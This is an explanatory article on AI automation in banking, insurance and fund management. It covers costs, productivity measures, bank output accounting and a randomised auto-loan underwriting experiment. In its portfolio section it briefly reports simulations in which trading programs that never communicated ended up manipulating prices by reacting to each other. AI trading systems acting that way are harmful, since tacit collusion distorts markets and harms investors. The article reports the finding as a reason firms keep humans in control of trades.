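# AI automation in finance: cost cuts and efficiency gains in risk pricing, investing and customer service

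## What is automated in lending, fund management and customer service

AI automation in finance means using software that learns from data to do work previously done by people at banks, insurers and investment firms, or by older programs that followed fixed rules. Research on its effects centres on three activities: deciding whom to lend to or insure and at what price, choosing investments, and answering customers. Companies often announce savings, but it is harder to tell whether finance also becomes more productive, because a firm can spend less simply by serving people worse.

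### How a lender, an insurer and a fund manager earn money

Banks charge borrowers more interest than they pay depositors, and the difference is called net interest income. They also collect fees for cards, accounts and advice. US banks earned $279.4 billion from these two sources in the last quarter of 2025, according to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's (FDIC) *Quarterly Banking Profile Fourth Quarter 2025*. That revenue had to cover bad loans as well as staff, branches and computers. Banks report these running costs as noninterest expense, which most automation projects are meant to reduce. Noninterest expense rose by $2.5 billion, or 1.6%, in the following quarter, according to the FDIC's *First Quarter 2026 Quarterly Banking Profile* (2026), which implies a total of roughly $160 billion a quarter.

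In a hypothetical example, a bank lends $10,000 for a year at 12%, expects $1,200 in interest, and pays $400 to fund the loan. Of borrowers like this one, 4% default, and the bank then loses three quarters of the loan, so it sets aside $300 for expected losses. Handling the application and repayments costs another $250, which leaves a profit of $250. AI can reduce the expected losses by predicting defaults better, so that the bank turns away more of the people who would have defaulted. It can also reduce handling costs through cheaper processing and shorter phone calls. But the bank might also use a model to find that this borrower would accept 14%. Charging that rate would move $200 from the borrower to the bank without producing anything new.

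Bank profits also change for reasons unrelated to software. The net interest margin, which is net interest income as a share of interest-earning assets, reached 3.39% at the end of 2025, its highest since early 2019. The FDIC said this was because banks' funding costs fell faster than the yield on their assets. The FDIC (2026) also reported that banks' combined profit rose 12% from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, reaching $90.1 billion. Swings that large from one quarter to the next would hide the effect of almost any new credit model or chatbot.

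An insurer collects premiums before it pays claims, and invests the money in between. Underwriting, the decision whether to insure an applicant and on what terms, requires the same kind of prediction as lending. Handling claims involves paperwork and conversation.

A fund manager usually charges a yearly fee on the money it manages. A 0.5% fee on a $1 billion fund brings in $5 million, whether or not the fund beats the market. Cheaper research therefore raises the manager's profit immediately. Better research first benefits clients through higher returns, and it raises the manager's profit only if it attracts more money or if the manager also takes a share of the gains, as happens at some funds.

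### From written rules to agents

Older business software follows instructions that a programmer wrote. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, contrasts this with AI models, which learn from examples and can therefore take on tasks whose rules nobody can spell out (*What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, 2026).

Three kinds of AI recur in the research, and *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance defines them most clearly. Classical machine learning fits a model to past cases with known outcomes, such as old loans that borrowers repaid or failed to repay. Generative AI builds on foundation models, which are very large models that a few specialised companies train once on huge amounts of text or other data and others then adapt. An AI agent receives a goal, splits it into steps, uses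 databases and other tools, and adjusts its plan based on the results.

In the Cambridge survey, 63% of financial firms ran internal workflows on a third-party foundation model. When such a firm replaces staff time with a language model, it saves only the difference between the wages and the supplier's bill.

### A loan application, step by step

The applicant fills in a form. The lender checks their identity and income, gets their credit file, estimates the chance of default, decides whether to lend, sets a rate, pays out the money, and later chases late payments.

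Ordinary software handled application forms, credit-file lookups, payouts and bookkeeping long before people talked about AI in banking. It also made many of the decisions, such as approving small consumer loans. Lenders have used scorecards since the second half of the twentieth century. Statisticians assign points for factors such as income and past arrears, and a computer approves everyone above a cut-off. A study that compares a new model with "traditional" lending may therefore be comparing it with either a scorecard or a person.

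Machine learning changed the estimate in the middle. Newer models use more variables and detect combinations that a points table misses, such as a short job history mattering less for someone with large savings. The boundary between machine learning and older methods is blurred, since the Cambridge definition of classical machine learning includes logistic regression, which many old scorecards used. Loan officers continued to handle cases where soft information matters. This is knowledge about a borrower that is hard to put into numbers, such as an impression of how well the owner runs a small business.

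Language models suit the paperwork around a lending decision. They can extract figures from payslips and bank statements, draft the credit memo for a business loan and answer the applicant's questions, and an agent can follow up on missing documents. Few firms plan to let an agent make the final decision. Insurance has similarly moved from rating tables to machine-learning models. *Agents of Change* (2026), by the British technology trade body techUK, describes insurers that already use AI in live operations to price supply-chain risk.

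### A portfolio decision

When a pension fund's manager considers buying shares in a carmaker, an analyst reads the accounts and the news and forecasts earnings. The portfolio manager weighs the forecast against the fund's other holdings and its risk limits, and decides whether to buy. A trader then splits the order into small pieces to avoid pushing up the price, and the back office settles the trade and reports to the client.

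Decades ago, fund managers automated settlement, risk-limit checks and much of the work of splitting large orders into smaller trades. Index funds don't need analysts' forecasts because they hold whatever a published index contains. Quantitative funds, which trade on formulas, use machine learning to combine many weak signals into a forecast and to score the tone of news. Analysts now use language models to summarise company filings, compare executives' statements from one quarter to the next, and write code to test ideas on past prices.

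People mostly still make the final decision. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades on its own, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese account of a *Financial Times* story. One worry it reports comes from Wharton School simulations, in which trading programs that never communicated could still end up manipulating prices by reacting to each other. The restriction can only apply to newer AI systems, because formula-based programs have long placed orders without human approval.

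### A customer call

When a customer calls her bank about a card payment she does not recognise, someone has to confirm who she is, find out what she wants, look up the payment, decide whether to refund it, block the card, and write up the call.

Phone menus and queueing software automated call routing before AI, and account screens showed employees the customer's records. Machine learning added speech recognition, predictions of why the customer is calling, and fraud scores that may flag a payment before the customer notices it. Some fraud scoring now uses foundation models. According to Cambridge Judge Business School, the payments company Stripe replaced hand-made rules with a foundation model that analyses sequences of payments, and its detection rate for card-testing, in which criminals try out stolen card numbers, rose from 59% to 97%.

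In customer service, language models can suggest replies for employees to use, write notes after a conversation, or talk to customers directly. An AI agent with access to the bank's systems could block a customer's card and order a new one.

### Assisting staff and replacing them

The same model can assist an employee or replace one for a particular task. It assists when it drafts a reply that an employee reads, corrects and sends, but it replaces the employee when its reply goes straight to the customer and the case closes there. Product names are a poor guide to which of these is happening. The Brazilian bank Nubank calls its service tools co-pilots, which suggests that a human is in control, yet Cambridge Judge Business School describes them as handling more than 2 million customer chats a month and freeing staff for other work.

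When a tool assists workers, researchers can count how many cases each worker resolves with and without it. If the tool does the task alone, they can study only the cases, and somebody has to check whether the customer's problem was really solved.

Barr cites research in which AI replaced labour in some tasks but total employment hardly changed, because workers moved to other tasks and firms expanded elsewhere.

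British financial firms report using AI agents far more to assist people than to replace them. In *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 105 firms answered detailed questions about agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 80% of them used agents to support decisions, 46% had agents that act within preset rules, and 22% had agents that need a person's approval for certain actions. Only 2%, or about two firms, had agents that start and finish actions with little human involvement. Agents sent automated messages to customers at 16% of firms, or 34% including deployments planned for the next year. No more than 9% had or planned agents that execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers.

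### How many firms use AI

The Cambridge team surveyed 352 financial firms between October 2025 and January 2026. Of these, 81% were at least piloting AI, and 14% said it was transforming their organisation. Three quarters used classical machine learning, 71% generative AI and 52% agents, though more than half of the agent users were still piloting them. Firms' use of AI varied widely by task.

| Task | Pilot or in development | Fully deployed |
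|---|---|---|
| Process automation | 47% | 32% |
| Customer support | 46% | 27% |
| Fraud detection | 28% | 29% |
| Credit risk and underwriting | 28% | 26% |
| Investment research | 34% | 18% |
| Trading and portfolio decisions | 24% | 8% |
| Insurance claims | 18% | 7% |
| Insurance underwriting | 13% | 7% |

The insurance rows look low partly because most respondents do not sell insurance. Credit scoring, the older use, has about as many finished systems as pilots, whereas customer support has clearly more pilots than finished systems. Over a third of the firms had fewer than 50 employees. Participation was voluntary, so firms enthusiastic about AI were probably more likely to answer.

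Other surveys give different figures, depending on who ran them and whom they asked. In the British survey, 86% of 196 firms used AI, up from 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022, though the regulators warn that the samples and questions changed between rounds. Finastra, which sells software to banks, surveyed 1,509 executives and managers in 11 markets, and Bizz Buzz reports that only 2% said their institution used no AI. Barr cites a US Census survey of December 2025 in which 17% of businesses of all kinds used AI, with a much higher share in finance and insurance. None of these percentages measures how much work has moved from people to AI, because a firm with one pilot and a firm that runs its whole call centre on AI both count as users.

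### How researchers estimate the effect

Any claim about what automation achieved depends on an estimate of what would have happened without it (the counterfactual). Studies make this estimate in different ways.

In a randomised trial, researchers randomly choose who gets the tool, for instance half the employees in a call centre. Any lasting difference between the two halves that is too large to be luck is therefore due to the tool. These trials are usually short and cover one firm.

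Companies often install software team by team. A staggered-rollout study compares teams that already have the tool with teams still waiting for it, before and after each switch. It overstates the tool's benefit if managers started with teams that were about to improve anyway.

An instrumental variable changes who gets the automated treatment but does not otherwise affect the result. If a lender sends applications to a model whenever its staff are busy, and the same sort of borrower applies at busy and quiet times, the length of the queue can serve as the instrument. The estimated effect holds only for applications whose handling depended on the queue.

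Synthetic difference-in-differences suits cases where a few banks or regions adopt a technology and many do not. Researchers weight the non-adopters and the earlier periods so that both groups follow parallel trends before adoption, then subtract the change among non-adopters from the change among adopters. A merger or new law that affects only the adopters at the time of adoption will still bias the estimate.

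In the Cambridge survey of executives, 40% of firms reported that AI had raised their profitability and 43% reported no change. These answers reflect what managers believe, and 55% of firms, including 76% of large institutions, said AI's value was hard to measure. The Cambridge team notes that the respondents were probably the people who had championed the projects, who had reasons to report success.

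Company claims, the figures that firms publish about themselves, often lack a comparison group. JPMorgan's Coach AI finds relevant research for the bank's advisers. Cambridge Judge Business School relays the company's claim that the tool contributed to a 20% rise in gross sales in asset and wealth management between 2023 and 2024. Stock markets rose strongly in both years, and the school's account gives no figure for advisers who worked without the tool.

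### Why the date of the technology matters

Academic studies often appear years after their data were collected, and the technology called "AI" has changed in that time. Foundation models made up 17% of AI uses in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). Two years later, generative AI made up 56% of the systems that British firms reported. The two categories do not match exactly, but a result on "AI in finance" from before 2023 almost certainly concerns classical machine learning or older methods.

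How much a study's age weakens its findings depends on the activity. Lenders still score borrowers with classical models, so a careful study of a credit model from the 2010s can describe a system much like one in use today. A test of an early chatbot is a poor guide to what a current agent can do in a conversation, and will tend to understate it. Findings about the technology's economic effects go out of date more slowly. For example, whether a lender passes its savings on to borrowers depends more on its competitors than on the version of the model.

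The baseline for comparison also changes over time. Employees in a 2020 study worked without a language model, but those in a 2026 study may already have one, so the same new tool would show a smaller gain today. Barr also describes evidence from manufacturing that productivity first falls after a firm adopts a new technology, while staff adjust, and rises later among firms that persist. A study that stops after six months may therefore measure only the initial decline.

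## Choosing what to measure

A well-run trial can show that a credit model raised a lender's profit without showing whether anyone else is better off. As in the earlier example of a $10,000 loan, profit can rise because the lender uses fewer resources, makes better decisions about whom to lend to, or charges more for the same loan. It can also rise because the service gets worse at the same price, for example when the lender answers the phone more slowly, or because customers take on some of the work, such as typing in their details and finding their way through a menu.

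Providing equally good service with fewer resources is an efficiency gain, while charging more for the same loan is a transfer from the borrower to the lender. A firm can also cut its costs by making its service worse or leaving customers to do unpaid work, but people outside the firm bear the burden. Customers don't always mind the work, and someone who checks her balance on her phone at midnight probably prefers doing it herself.

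### Three plans for one lender

A hypothetical lender has $1 billion of loans to 100,000 borrowers. It spends $10 million a year on operations: $8 million to pay 100 employees and $2 million for supplies and services. After paying for the money it lends, its annual income before operating expenses and loan losses is $25 million. Each year 2% of the loans default and the lender loses half of each, or $10 million. That leaves a profit of $5 million.

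Under plan A, software replaces 25 employees. The lender saves $2 million in wages and pays $1.5 million for the software, so profit rises by $0.5 million.

Under plan B, a better credit model cuts the default rate by one percentage point, and the lender lends that money to borrowers who repay instead. Defaults fall by $10 million. The lender would have lost half of that, so profit rises by $5 million.

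Under plan C, a pricing model shows that borrowers will accept an interest rate half a percentage point higher, which comes to $5 million on $1 billion of loans.

Plans B and C produce the same profit figure, but in plan C the same people get the same loans, and the lender's gain equals the extra interest they pay. If the higher rate leads some of them to borrow less, society loses a little, because some loans that were worth making are no longer made.

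Society's gain from plan B depends on what the defaulters would have done with the money. Suppose they were businesses that would have spent $10 million on equipment, failed, and resold it for $5 million, wasting $5 million of real resources. If the lender finances sound businesses instead, that $5 million is an allocative gain, and the total could be higher if those businesses earn more from the money than they pay in interest.

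Now suppose the defaulters were households that would have spent $10 million on furniture and holidays and repaid half. The lender would have lost $5 million, but the households would have enjoyed $5 million of purchases they never paid for. Refusing the loans therefore mostly shifts $5 million from the households to the lender, and society gains only what it saves in debt collection, court time and distress. If a rival lends to the same households and they default, society saves nothing. The model will also refuse some people who would have repaid, and no one's accounts will record their loss. A fall in the default rate is therefore weak evidence of an efficiency gain unless researchers also know whom the lender refused and what those people did next. The same caution applies to the auto-loan experiment in the next section.

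Plan A adds a tenth as much profit, but it is easier to defend as an efficiency gain. The $2 million in wages is a real saving for society if the 25 employees find work of similar value elsewhere. If they spend a year unemployed, the lender still saves the money, but society loses their output and gets nothing in return. But part of the $1.5 million software bill may be the supplier's profit, in which case the software uses less than $1.5 million in resources.

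The borrowers' time matters too. If the software makes each of the 100,000 borrowers spend an extra fifteen minutes a year on the phone or filling in forms, they lose 25,000 hours in total. At $20 an hour, that is $500,000, which cancels the saving.

### Four common measures

Analysts rarely know enough to trace every gain and loss in this way, so they rely on ratios.

- Labour productivity = value added ÷ hours worked. Value added is a firm's income minus what it buys from other firms.
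- Total factor productivity = output ÷ (labour^a × capital^b × purchased inputs^c), where a, b and c are each input's share of total cost and add up to 1.
- Unit cost = total cost ÷ units of output.
- Cost-to-income ratio = operating expenses ÷ operating income.

The three plans affect these measures very differently. The table assumes that all employees work the same hours.

| | Before | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
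|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | $5m | $5.5m | $10m | $10m |
| Value added per employee | $230,000 | $287,000 | $230,000 | $280,000 |
| Operating cost per $100 of loans | $1.00 | $0.95 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Cost-to-income ratio | 40% | 38% | 40% | 33% |

Labour productivity rises by 25% under plan A, although the lender's operating costs fall by only 5%, because the lender has replaced labour with software and the measure counts only labour as an input. Productivity rises almost as much under plan C, where the lender charges a higher rate but nobody works differently. A statistician can remove this second error by adjusting for prices, but must first work out how much of the higher rate is a price increase and how much pays for better service.

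Total factor productivity counts the software as well as the staff, so plan A raises it by about 5%, which is much closer to the truth. But economists calculate it as a remainder, the part of output that measured inputs do not explain, so any input they fail to measure inflates the result. The borrowers' extra fifteen minutes are one such input. A decline in service that no price index picks up also inflates the result.

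Whether automation cuts unit cost can depend on the unit. Suppose a bank handles 100,000 customer contacts a year at $5 each, and every contact resolves a problem. It installs a chatbot that cuts the cost to $3 per contact but resolves the problem in only half of all contacts, so customers have to write in twice on average. The bank now handles 200,000 contacts a year and spends $600,000 instead of $500,000. Cost per contact has fallen by 40%, but cost per resolved problem has risen from $5 to $6. Readers of accounts of Klarna, a payments company that replaced service staff with AI, need to check whether cost fell per contact or per resolved problem.

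Bank executives and investors watch the cost-to-income ratio closely, but in the example it improves most under the plan that produces nothing. It does not change under plan B, because banks subtract loan losses after they calculate operating income. The ratio can also fall when a bank moves into high-interest, high-default lending, or when market interest rates widen its margin, as happened at US banks in 2025.

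Development economists often use the gap between lending and deposit rates instead. The World Bank describes this interest spread as a commonly accepted measure of the cost of financial intermediation to society. Its researchers studied a related measure, the net interest margin, at more than 14,000 banks in 160 countries and split it into cost and profit. Without that split, plan C would look like a rise in the cost of running a bank.

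### What does a bank produce?

All of these measures except the cost-to-income ratio need a figure for output, and bank output is unusually hard to measure. A carmaker can count its cars and look up their prices, but a bank often charges through interest rates, without a separate bill, for checking borrowers, keeping deposits safe and processing payments.

Statisticians therefore estimate the missing price. They choose a reference rate, meant to be the pure cost of money with no service attached, and treat the gaps on either side of it as payment for services:

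- services to borrowers = (loan rate − reference rate) × loans
- services to depositors = (reference rate − deposit rate) × deposits

With a reference rate of 4%, a $100 loan at 7% includes $3 of services, and a $100 deposit that pays 1% includes another $3. National accountants call the total "financial intermediation services indirectly measured", or FISIM. The UK Statistics Authority (2025) stressed in its comments on a draft of new international accounting rules that the implicit service is "an imputation, not a legal obligation". The customer owes interest, and the service charge appears only in the statistics.

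These estimates are large enough to add about 2% to Britain's gross domestic product (GDP), according to the country's statistics office, the ONS (2017). In the United States, the estimated services that banks, credit agencies and investment companies provide to borrowers grew by 48%, from $310.7 billion in 2020 to $459.5 billion in 2024, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Borrower services* series. The figures are in current dollars, so the rise combines more lending, wider spreads and inflation, and does not show that banks did 48% more for their borrowers.

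Whether a change in this estimate affects GDP depends on who the customer is. The European Commission's *Financial intermediation services indirectly measured (FISM)* explains that European rules count a bank's services to a business as one of that business's inputs, so any addition to the bank's output is subtracted from the customer's output. Home owners' mortgages get the same treatment because the rules count home owners as producers of housing. Services that households use as consumers do add to GDP. If the lender in the example applied plan C to business loans, the accounts would show $5 million more output in finance and $5 million less elsewhere, before any adjustment for prices. If it applied the plan to consumer loans, GDP at current prices would rise by $5 million.

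Economists also disagree about the reference rate. Statisticians traditionally used a nearly risk-free rate, such as the yield on government debt. Basu, Inklaar and Wang (2008), in *The Value of Risk*, argued that using this rate overstates bank output. Suppose again that a bank lends at 7% while government debt yields 4%, and that a bond exactly as risky as the loan yields 6%. The traditional method counts $3 of services in a $100 loan. Basu and colleagues would count only $1, the interest above what the equally risky bond yields. The other $2 consists of compensation for expected defaults and a risk premium, which rewards investors for holding loans that tend to go bad when the economy is weak.

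Basu and colleagues mainly argue that the traditional method treats risk premiums inconsistently. When a company issues a bond, it pays bondholders a risk premium, which the accounts treat as income from capital, not as payment for anything the bondholders produced. If the company borrows from a bank instead, the traditional method treats the same premium as payment for a service, so the company's measured output falls even though its factories make exactly what they made before. Basu and colleagues treat the premium as a transfer of income from borrowers to the bank's shareholders, who bear the risk. They define the bank's product as checking and monitoring borrowers and processing transactions.

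The opposing view is that bearing risk is itself a service, for which customers willingly pay. The case against that view is strong if a bank loan and an equally risky bond should be treated the same way, and it is hard to see why they should not. In practice, the equally risky bond is difficult to find. Basu and colleagues compared business loans with commercial paper (companies' short-term debt), consumer loans with securities backed by such loans, and mortgages with mortgage-backed securities. None of these is a perfect match. For the riskier business loans, they assumed that all the extra interest was payment for risk. They acknowledge that this probably overstates the risk premium, since risky borrowers also need more checking. Elsewhere they chose securities safer than the loans, which understates it.

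They found that the US accounts overstated bank output by an average of 21% between 1997 and 2007, and GDP by 0.3%. In the last quarter of 2007, the correction cut the estimated value of services to borrowers by more than half, to $88.2 billion. On the official figures, banks also relied more heavily on buildings and equipment than oil refineries did, and earned a return on them 8 percentage points above the private-sector average. Both anomalies largely disappeared after the correction. The ONS obtained a comparable result for Britain, where an experimental adjustment for default risk would remove up to 0.7 of the 2 percentage points that the estimated services add to GDP.

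The choice of reference rate affects how automation shows up in the statistics. With a risk-free reference rate, a bank that uses a new model to move into riskier loans at higher rates appears to produce more, even if it does no more work. Adjusting the reference rate for risk corrects this, but a lender that gains pricing power still shows a larger output at current prices. This is because, in the theory that Basu and colleagues use, the service charge equals the cost of processing a loan multiplied by a markup that depends on competition.

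### Philippon's unit cost of finance

The same difficulties affect the best-known estimate of whether technology has made finance cheaper. *On Fintech and Financial Inclusion* (Philippon, 2019) divides the yearly income of the US finance industry (wages plus profits) by the assets it helps to create and look after. Those assets are household debt, the debt and shares of non-financial companies, and deposits and similar safe holdings. The result has stayed at around 2% for 130 years. This means that it costs about two cents a year to create and maintain a dollar of financial assets, or that savers earn about two percentage points less than borrowers pay.

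The period runs from 1886 to 2015, so it covers the telephone, the mainframe and the internet. Philippon concludes that the people who use financial services did not benefit from improvements in information technology. In *Costly Financial Intermediation in Neoclassical Growth Theory*, Prescott, Mehra and Piguillem (2011) found a similar figure for borrowing and lending between US households. In 2007 the amount borrowed and lent was 1.7 times national income, and handling it used resources worth at least 3.4% of national income, which again implies a cost of about 2%.

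In *Discussion of "On the Cost of Financial Intermediation"*, Crouzet uses a simple growth model in which companies borrow to finance all their equipment. In this model, if the unit cost of financial intermediation rises by one percentage point, companies buy less equipment and the economy's output ends up permanently lower by about 5%, though its growth rate does not change.

Philippon's ratio measures what users pay, including the industry's profits, so it differs from an operating cost per loan. Plan C would raise it by half a cent per dollar lent. Plan A would lower it by 0.15 cents, even though borrowers would pay the same as before. That drop is three times the lender's actual saving, because the software supplier's income does not count as income of the finance industry. As banks buy more of their technology from outside companies, part of any fall in the ratio may come from this shift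 alone.

Some critics object to the income figure. Cochrane (2013), in *Finance*, pointed out that investment fees are a transfer, "like gambling losses", and do not measure the resources that fund managers use. Cochrane also noted that funds replaced work that investors used to do for themselves, unpaid and unmeasured, much as hiring a house cleaner raises GDP. Phone menus and online forms move work in the opposite direction, from paid staff to unpaid customers, and make finance look cheaper than it is. Bazot (2014), in *Financial Consumption and the Cost of Finance*, noted that value added leaves out the dividends, interest and capital gains that banks earn on securities they own, even though this money also pays wages and profits. After adding it back for several European countries, Bazot found that the unit cost rose in all of them except France over the four decades to 2007.

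Assets are also an imperfect denominator because a dollar of assets does not represent a fixed amount of work. Basu and colleagues observe that arranging a $1 million mortgage takes far less than ten times the work of arranging a $100,000 one. The cost per dollar should therefore fall as loans and portfolios grow, even without new technology, which makes the lack of a decline more puzzling. A change in the mix of customers could explain some of this, since poorer households and young companies need more checking per dollar. The share of the poorer 40% of US households with some debt rose from 53% to 61% between 1989 and 2007. Philippon adjusted for such changes and still found no significant long-run decline in the cost per dollar.

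An average can also hide opposite trends. Cochrane cites estimates that the typical fee of an actively managed share fund fell from 2.19% of assets in 1980 to 1% in 2007. Over the same years, wealthy investors and institutions moved money into hedge funds, which charge far more. Cochrane interprets the overall pattern as a rise in demand for financial services rather than a failure to become efficient. Bazot (2014) attributes the high European costs of the 1970s and 1980s to high nominal interest rates, which widened the gap between the interest banks charged and the interest they paid.

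No one can say which part of finance failed to get cheaper. Crouzet quotes Philippon's warning that even perfect data would not settle how to divide shared costs among a bank's activities. In the research Crouzet discusses, the unit cost for banks alone rose from the time spending on information technology took off until the deregulation of US banking was complete, and then fell.

International comparisons suggest that unit costs in finance need not stay flat. Bazot (2018), in *Financial intermediation cost, rents, and productivity*, covered 20 countries from 1970 to 2015 and found that unit costs fell in most of them. In the United States, Britain and Canada, the financial sector appears to have kept most of its productivity gains, while elsewhere they reached customers as lower costs. Using a sample of 15 countries, Bazot (2024), in *Deregulation and Financial Intermediation Cost*, suggested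 that costs stagnated in the United States and Britain because competition weakened and because deregulation, already far advanced there in the 1980s, had less scope to reduce costs further. On this account, technology made finance more productive, but few of the savings reached customers.

Philippon's update reports that the US unit cost began to decline after the 2008 financial crisis, and attributes this to technology and stronger competition. The decline is small compared with the 130 years of stability before it. The data end in 2015, so they show how finance absorbed earlier waves of computing but not how language models affect costs.

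### Automation that saves little

Automation may raise productivity only slightly, even when firms choose it freely. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) describes production as a list of tasks, each done by either people or machines. When a machine takes over a task, the workers who did it lose that work (the displacement effect). Production also becomes cheaper, so firms may expand and hire people for the remaining tasks (the productivity effect). Over time, new tasks appear that people do better than machines, which restores some of the demand for labour.

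The displacement effect depends on how much work the machine takes over, while the productivity effect depends on how much cheaper the machine is. In plan A, the automated work accounts for 20% of the lender's operating costs, and the software does it for 25% less, so total operating costs fall by 20% × 25%, or 5%. With a quarter of the staff gone, the lender would have to make a third more loans to need all 100 employees again. But even if it passed the entire saving on to borrowers, it could cut its interest rate by only 0.05 percentage points, and few people would borrow more as a result.

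Acemoglu and Restrepo call such tools "so-so technologies" and consider them a greater threat to workers than brilliant technologies, which cut production costs enough that firms expand. In Robohub's *Study finds stronger links between automation and inequality*, Acemoglu gives self-checkout tills and airlines' automated phone menus as examples. Both shift work onto the customer and save the company a little money, as a bank's phone menu does.

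Acemoglu and Restrepo support the theory with evidence from US industries. They attribute the slower growth of employment over three decades to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, as well as fewer new tasks and weaker productivity growth. In a later survey, Restrepo finds wide support in other studies for the displacement effect, but describes this support as qualitative and points to shortcomings in the research.

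One reply is that "so-so" describes a technology at a particular date and price. If the software in plan A cost $0.5 million instead of $1.5 million, the saving would triple while the number of jobs lost stayed the same. Prices for a given level of AI ability have tended to fall quickly, and firms also take time to learn how to use a new tool, as in the manufacturing evidence that Barr described. MIT Sloan reports that one of Acemoglu's own examples is Tesla's attempt to fully automate its California assembly plant, which led to delays and malfunctions and which Elon Musk later called a mistake. Tesla used the technology before it was ready, so the example is weaker evidence about what the same technology can do once it works.

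Another reply is that the calculation covers only tasks that a machine does more cheaply, whereas in finance it may also do them better. Plan B displaces nobody and adds ten times as much profit as plan A. The benefit to society depends on the borrowers. But the lender loses $10 million a year to defaults and its entire payroll is $8 million, so it has at least as much to gain from better lending as from lower wages.

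The industry evidence is also ambiguous. Acemoglu and Restrepo infer changes in tasks partly from labour's share of value added, which automation always reduces in their model. In the example, that share falls from 35% to 28% under plan A and to 29% under plan C, which automates no one's job. Someone with only the lender's accounts could easily mistake a price rise for automation. Headcounts and records of who does which task would show which had happened, but banks seldom publish them in enough detail.

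## Testing automated loan decisions against human underwriters

Lenders began using formulas to make credit decisions decades ago. In *The Impact of Credit Scoring on Consumer Lending*, Einav, Jenkins and Levin (2013) studied a large auto finance company that adopted automated scoring, and estimated that its profit rose by about $1,000 per loan. Roughly half of the increase came from screening out high-risk borrowers and half from offering more generous loans to safer ones. A study of one company's switch to new technology has to separate the technology's effect from other changes at the time.

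Comparing lenders raises a different problem, because borrowers choose where to apply. Fuster, Plosser, Schnabl and Vickery (2019) found that technology-based mortgage lenders processed applications faster than traditional lenders and had fewer defaults. According to *Human vs. Machine* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2020), Fuster et al. attributed the difference in defaults to safer borrowers choosing those lenders.

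Jansen and colleagues avoided both problems by studying a lender that randomly chose who handled each application. The final version of their study, *Rise of the Machines*, appeared in *Management Science* in 2025.

### The auto-loan experiment

The lender buys subprime car loans, which go to people with poor credit records. After a customer chooses a car, the dealer sends her application to several lenders. Each interested lender bids an interest rate and a discount, the amount it will subtract from the loan's face value when it buys the loan from the dealer. The dealer compares this lender's bid with those of three to ten competitors and takes the best. The winner then checks the borrower's details and pays the dealer.

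At first, human underwriters decided which loans to bid for and on what terms. At the end of 2012, the lender installed software that could do the whole task, but kept its underwriters. From then on, it randomly assigned each application to the software or an underwriter, with a 50% chance of each. Dealers and borrowers didn't know about the experiment. By July 2019, about 2 million applications had led to 140,000 loans, according to a 2021 presentation by Jansen, Nguyen and Shams.

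The software was simple by today's standards. The online appendix to *Rise of the Machines* describes a regression equation that estimates default risk from credit score, income and other risk factors. The human underwriters followed guidelines that sorted borrowers into a few risk tiers, each with its own interest rate. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about modern machine learning than about simple formulas.

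Jansen and colleagues compared loans only with others from the same month. This mattered because the managers grew more confident in the software and, near the end, sent it more than half of the applications. Otherwise, the software's loans would have been newer on average than the human underwriters' loans, and a change in the economy could have looked like a difference in skill.

### Measuring the profit on a loan

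For a loan that has ended, Jansen and colleagues calculate:

- profit = present value of the borrower's payments + present value of anything recovered after a default − initial investment
- profit ratio = profit ÷ initial investment

Present value means a dollar counts for less the later it arrives. The initial investment is the amount financed, minus the discount, plus any fee the lender pays the dealer.

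Suppose the lender invests $10,000 in a loan and the borrower's payments have a present value of $14,000. The profit ratio is 40%. Another borrower stops paying after $4,700, and the lender recovers $3,500 by selling the car. The lender has received $8,200, so the ratio is −18%. If 23.5% of borrowers default in this way and the rest repay like the first borrower, the average ratio is 26.4%. This default rate and average ratio match the real results for loans that human underwriters approved.

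The software's loans had a profit ratio 2.7 percentage points higher than the 26.4% for human underwriters' loans. The published abstract reports this as a relative increase of 10.2%, and reading that figure as percentage points would overstate the gain almost fourfold. The 6.8% fall in defaults is also relative, equal to a drop of 1.6 percentage points.

About 120,000 of the 141,000 loans had repayment schedules that extended past July 2019, when the data ended, so Jansen and colleagues estimated the missing payments with a model trained on more than 15 years of the lender's earlier loans. The model was only moderately accurate. Given one loan that defaulted and one that did not, it rated the defaulted loan as riskier 71% of the time. But the result doesn't depend on these estimates, because the software still led by 2.5 points among the roughly 19,000 loans whose full term had passed.

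In the 2020 draft, the two groups of loans defaulted equally often during the first 18 months, and a clear gap appeared only at 24 months, so a shorter study would have missed part of the effect.

The profit formula leaves out underwriters' pay and the cost of the software, so the 10.2% measures the quality of the lender's decisions. Payroll savings were probably much smaller. Indarte (2021), in a discussion of *Rise of the Machines*, reports that the lender paid underwriters an average of $41 per contract, plus a quarterly amount that depended on how their loans performed. On the average loan of about $17,800, a gain of 2.7 points is worth roughly $480, nearly twelve times the payment per contract.

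The draft's one direct sign of faster work is that the lender paid dealers about half a day, or 4.3%, sooner on the software's loans.

### Higher interest rates or better selection?

The software's loans carried interest rates 0.44 percentage points higher on average than those of human underwriters. Among loans with similar recorded characteristics, such as credit score and loan size, the difference was 0.29 points. This part of the gain is a transfer from borrowers to the lender, like plan C in the previous section.

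The higher rates may have added about 1 point to the profit ratio, by a rough calculation. On a 69-month loan at about 19%, an extra 0.44 percentage points of interest costs a borrower who makes every scheduled payment about 1.7% of the amount borrowed. Few borrowers did so, since 55% of the loans whose full term had passed were repaid early and 32% ended in default. The 1-point estimate assumes that these loans ended halfway through their term on average.

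In the example above, the lender's profit ratio is 58 points lower on a default than on a repaid loan, so avoiding 1.6 defaults per 100 loans adds about 0.9 points. On these assumptions, higher interest rates explain a little over a third of the 2.7-point gain, and about 0.8 points remain after accounting for both factors. Some of that remainder probably came from the slightly larger discounts on the software's loans, which are a transfer from the dealer, and some from selling repossessed cars for more. These proportions are only rough because the loss figures are invented.

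Defaults fell despite higher interest rates, which normally make default more likely by raising payments, so the software must have bid for and won a better set of loans. As with plan B, society gains little if a rival made the bad loans instead. That is likely when lenders bid against each other, because the lender that underestimates a borrower's risk tends to offer the lowest rate and win. The experiment followed one lender's loans, so it could not measure how often this happened.

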